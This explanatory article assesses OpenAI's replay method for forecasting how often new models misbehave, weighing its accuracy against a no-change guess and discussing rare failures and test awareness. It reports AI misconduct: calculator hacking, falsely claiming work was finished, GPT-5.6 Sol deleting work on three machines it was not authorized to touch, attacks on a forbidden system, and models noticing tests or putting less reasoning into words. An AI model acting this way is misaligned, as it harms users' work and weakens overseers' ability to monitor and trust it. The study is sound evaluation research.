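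Williams and colleagues checked this for nine kinds of harmful content and three changes of model, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. In 13 of the 27 comparisons, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the hard prompts in seven (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses were on extremism, where the test was saturated. Every model had a perfect score, so the test could not indicate a direction. In the other 14 comparisons, where the rates changed less, the hard prompts were right nine times and the simulation eight. The simulation's advantage was limited to large changes, which matter most to a developer. Only four of the 13 large changes involved GPT-5.4, and the researchers worked out the simulation's predictions for the other nine after the real rates were known.

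### Compared with guessing no change

The old model's real rate is itself a forecast, and it costs nothing to make. To compare it with the simulation, the researchers scored each forecast *p* against the real rate *r* with

−*r* log *p* − (1 − *r*) log(1 − *p*)

Lower scores are better. The simulation had the better score for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66 in a test of whether it was better). The forecasts from before the release also did not significantly beat the guess of no change (*p* = 0.64) or estimates based on the hard prompts (*p* = 0.13). The final comparison with the hard-prompt estimates gives *p* = 0.047, but it includes corrections the researchers made after seeing the outcomes, and they warn against treating it as confirmation.

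The score gives most weight to common behaviors. The simulation's errors on fabricated facts and calculator hacking worsened its score more than its success on lies about tools improved it. The score also penalizes overestimates more than underestimates. For a rare behavior, a forecast ten times too high adds about 6.7*r* to the best possible score, while one ten times too low adds 1.4*r*. Wu and Hilton's score for rare outputs penalizes underestimates more.

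Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did much better where rates changed. Its error was smaller than that of a no-change guess for eight of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the other nine. But this comparison favors the simulation, because choosing behaviors that changed that much guarantees that the no-change guess is off by a factor of at least 1.5. A developer also can't know before release which behaviors those will be, and can only see where the simulation predicts a large change. The simulation predicted that eight behaviors would change by a factor of at least 1.5 from GPT-5.2's real rates, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction for five of them.

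Across 60 forecasts for three models, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Almost any sensible forecast would have a high correlation, because some behaviors are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the guess that rates would not change. Both were typically off by a factor of about 1.5.

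OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study for a wider audience, compares the simulation with the no-change guess only where rates changed a lot. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* repeats the 92% and 54% figures but does not mention the no-change guess. Readers of either article could easily overestimate the strength of the evidence for the method.

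### Different prompts or an unfaithful replay

A forecast can be wrong because people send the new model different prompts, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after its release. If *r*(5.4 → 5.2) is its rate of misbehavior when replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, *r*(5.4 → 5.4) is its rate when replayed on its own, and *r*(5.4) is its real rate, then

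*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4)]

The left side is the total error of the forecast. The first ratio on the right is the error from using old conversations, and the second is the error from the replay itself. These two errors can partly cancel. Suppose the real rate is 20, the replay on GPT-5.4's own conversations gives 10, and the forecast is 15. The replay halves the rate and the old conversations raise it by half, so the forecast is only 25% too low.

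For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the replay. Without the errors it introduced, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, so the replay must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they say they have since fixed.

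This is encouraging, because OpenAI can correct its own software more easily than it can predict what people will ask. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar products released a few months apart. A model with a major new tool could attract requests that do not appear in any old conversation.

Rates also change while a model is in use. For the typical behavior, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions may partly explain this. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period and now think it would have been better to sample the most recent ones.

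### Failures too rare to appear

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a replay of 200,000 messages could easily contain no failures, while a billion real replies would contain about 5,000. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying risky conversations more often and correcting for the oversampling, similar to importance sampling, but they have not tested this.

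Finding an unknown kind of misbehavior takes more cases than measuring a known one. The researchers assumed that their audit would detect any behavior that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 real replies. A behavior with a rate of one in 35,000 would occur 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The researchers allowed for up to ten such behaviors, which makes the chance of missing at least one no more than 5%. The audit found no new kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.4.

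That calculation depends on the audit noticing everything that occurs ten times, and there is little evidence that it does. The audit would have found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, where the behavior first appeared. But this is only one case, the behavior was fairly common, and OpenAI already knew about it when the researchers ran the check.

### Only the next reply

In Laban and colleagues' dialogue tests, models kept building on their own premature guesses. The replay can't show whether a new model does this, because the old model wrote all the earlier replies and the conversation ends once the new model has answered. Williams and colleagues tried simulating more turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in the forecasts, but give no figures.

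The error analysis provides some indirect support. GPT-5.4 was replayed both on GPT-5.2's conversations and on its own, which include its earlier replies and the users' reactions to them. Switching between the two changed no rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. For these 20 behaviors and two similar models, earlier replies from the wrong model therefore mattered much less than the faulty replay.

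However, the grader judges only the last reply, both in the replay and after release. If a model says in its third reply that a medicine is safe with alcohol and in its tenth that it isn't, no category on the list covers the contradiction. The rates measured after release also exclude such contradictions, so comparing the forecast with them would not reveal the gap.

The replay could also miss failures that build up slowly. If a new model agrees a little more with a user's delusion in each reply, the conversation might be dangerous after 20 turns, but a conversation with a steadier old model would never have reached that point. The forecast for encouraging emotional dependence was three times too low. Slow build-up over many turns could explain this, but errors in the replay could explain it equally well. There is a similar problem with people who try to get around a model's safety rules.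 They reword their requests after each refusal, and the old conversations contain only the wordings they tried on the old model.

OpenAI covers some of these cases with user simulators that hold long, difficult conversations about mental health, emotional dependence and self-harm. A grader judges every reply, which can reveal problems that emerge only in long exchanges, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model. On mental health, the share of acceptable replies rose from 82.0% for GPT-5.5 to 99.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the replay also predicted an improvement. But these conversations are deliberately hard, so they do not show how often problems occur in real use. The replay gives realistic rates only for single replies, so OpenAI has no realistic rate for failures that take many turns to develop.

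### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders can't use OpenAI's records, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, the public collection from which Schwarzer and Niekum took their toxic prompts. Its conversations date from 2023 and 2024, when volunteers shared their chats in exchange for free access to older models. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When the researchers used the WildChat results to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time.

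*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. They were much worse for six behaviors connected with tools and longer tasks, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. This is unsurprising, because about two thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these six behaviors as for the rest, which is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for a group of eight behaviors that includes all six.

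Graders use a model's private reasoning to detect dishonesty, but outsiders usually can't read it. Hiding the reasoning raised the average error for dishonest behaviors only from 3.6 to 4.0, though forecasts of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

Public conversations also let researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained any misbehavior. For 11 of the models, they compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for inventing conversations that might provoke serious misbehavior. The two rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.97), although Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some model names in the Petri results from release dates. GPT-5.4 might also favor other OpenAI models. Using o3 as the judge barely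 changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule out such a bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

Short, ordinary chats probably don't reveal how prone a model is to the serious misbehavior that Petri looks for. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings might mainly reflect common faults, such as made-up facts and poor judgment about when to refuse. If so, the agreement between the rankings would be weak evidence about dangerous behavior.

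### Whether the model suspects a test

A model may behave better than it would in real use if a conversation looks like a test. Williams and colleagues checked for this by having a separate copy of GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from tests. The transcripts came from GPT-5.2's real conversations, replays of them, and six groups of ordinary tests. The copy classified as tests 5.4% of the real conversations, 5.1% of the replays, and 99–100% of the transcripts in each group of tests. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called `solution.py` were obvious clues. Many of the real conversations it misclassified involved homework or users trying out the model.

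A model that can recognize a test when asked does not necessarily think about being tested while it works. The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for thoughts about how someone might grade or monitor it. They found such thoughts in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of replays and 0.8–76% of the ordinary tests. This is strong evidence that replayed chats seem natural to a model, at least when the conversations are its own.

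The evidence is weaker for coding agents, because the replay has to imitate their tools. A second language model makes up the tools' responses, since letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. They showed a judge a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real. At first the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the tool simulator had the original run, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

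OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original runs. The original runs came from a mixture of models, so part of the difference between 9.6% and 0.76% may be due to Astra and not to the replay. Measuring how often Astra's reasoning shows this awareness in its own real work would settle the question.

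Astra's true level of suspicion could also be higher, the news site Transformer points out, because Astra puts less of its thinking into words than earlier models did. This could weaken the replay's other results, since the graders depend on written reasoning to detect dishonesty. Tomek Korbak, who co-wrote the replay study, said he was "deeply worried" by the trend.

### Forecasts in later system cards

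OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts but has not always been able to check them. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the method experimental and warned of sometimes significant biases. Removing personal details from the conversations may have caused some of this bias by leading the grader to report fabricated facts where there were none. By July, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with the real rates.

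For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with both the new model and GPT-5.5, then compared the results. This cancels out any bias that affects both models equally. The company predicted a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. It reported changes as significant at the 10% level without correcting for the number of categories, so chance would produce about one significant change in every ten categories. It also found no calculator hacking in the simulation. This result deserves some caution because the same kind of forecast was badly wrong for GPT-5.4, and because the comparison would miss the behavior if the replay suppressed it in both models.

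The replay of coding tasks predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that users would strongly object to. OpenAI saw a rise of similar size when it monitored its staff's use of the model. This is the best example of a forecast that was later confirmed, although some of the replayed tasks came from an earlier version of Sol. In one case at OpenAI, a user had authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines. It could not find them, so it deleted work on three other machines without asking.

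To test Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks. The grader flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a difference of nearly four standard errors. The difference remained after excluding tasks on which either model mentioned a test. But the replay covered only the final turn of each task, and harm can develop over a longer series of actions. OpenAI argues, in an account of its safeguards for long-running models, that tests should match the length of real runs and that developers should ask what outcome a sequence of actions is leading to.

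*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Astra improved much less in the replay than in tests aimed at particular failures. In one such test, Sol attacked a forbidden system in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. The post argues that OpenAI had trained away specific failures without fixing their cause. That is possible, but a targeted test covers one kind of misbehavior and the replay covers 11, which could by itself explain the difference. The post also says that milder misbehavior was almost equally common in both models, but the system card reports it in 13.6% of Astra's runs and 19.5% of Sol's. The replay is the better guide to how much users would notice the improvement, because its tasks come from ordinary work.
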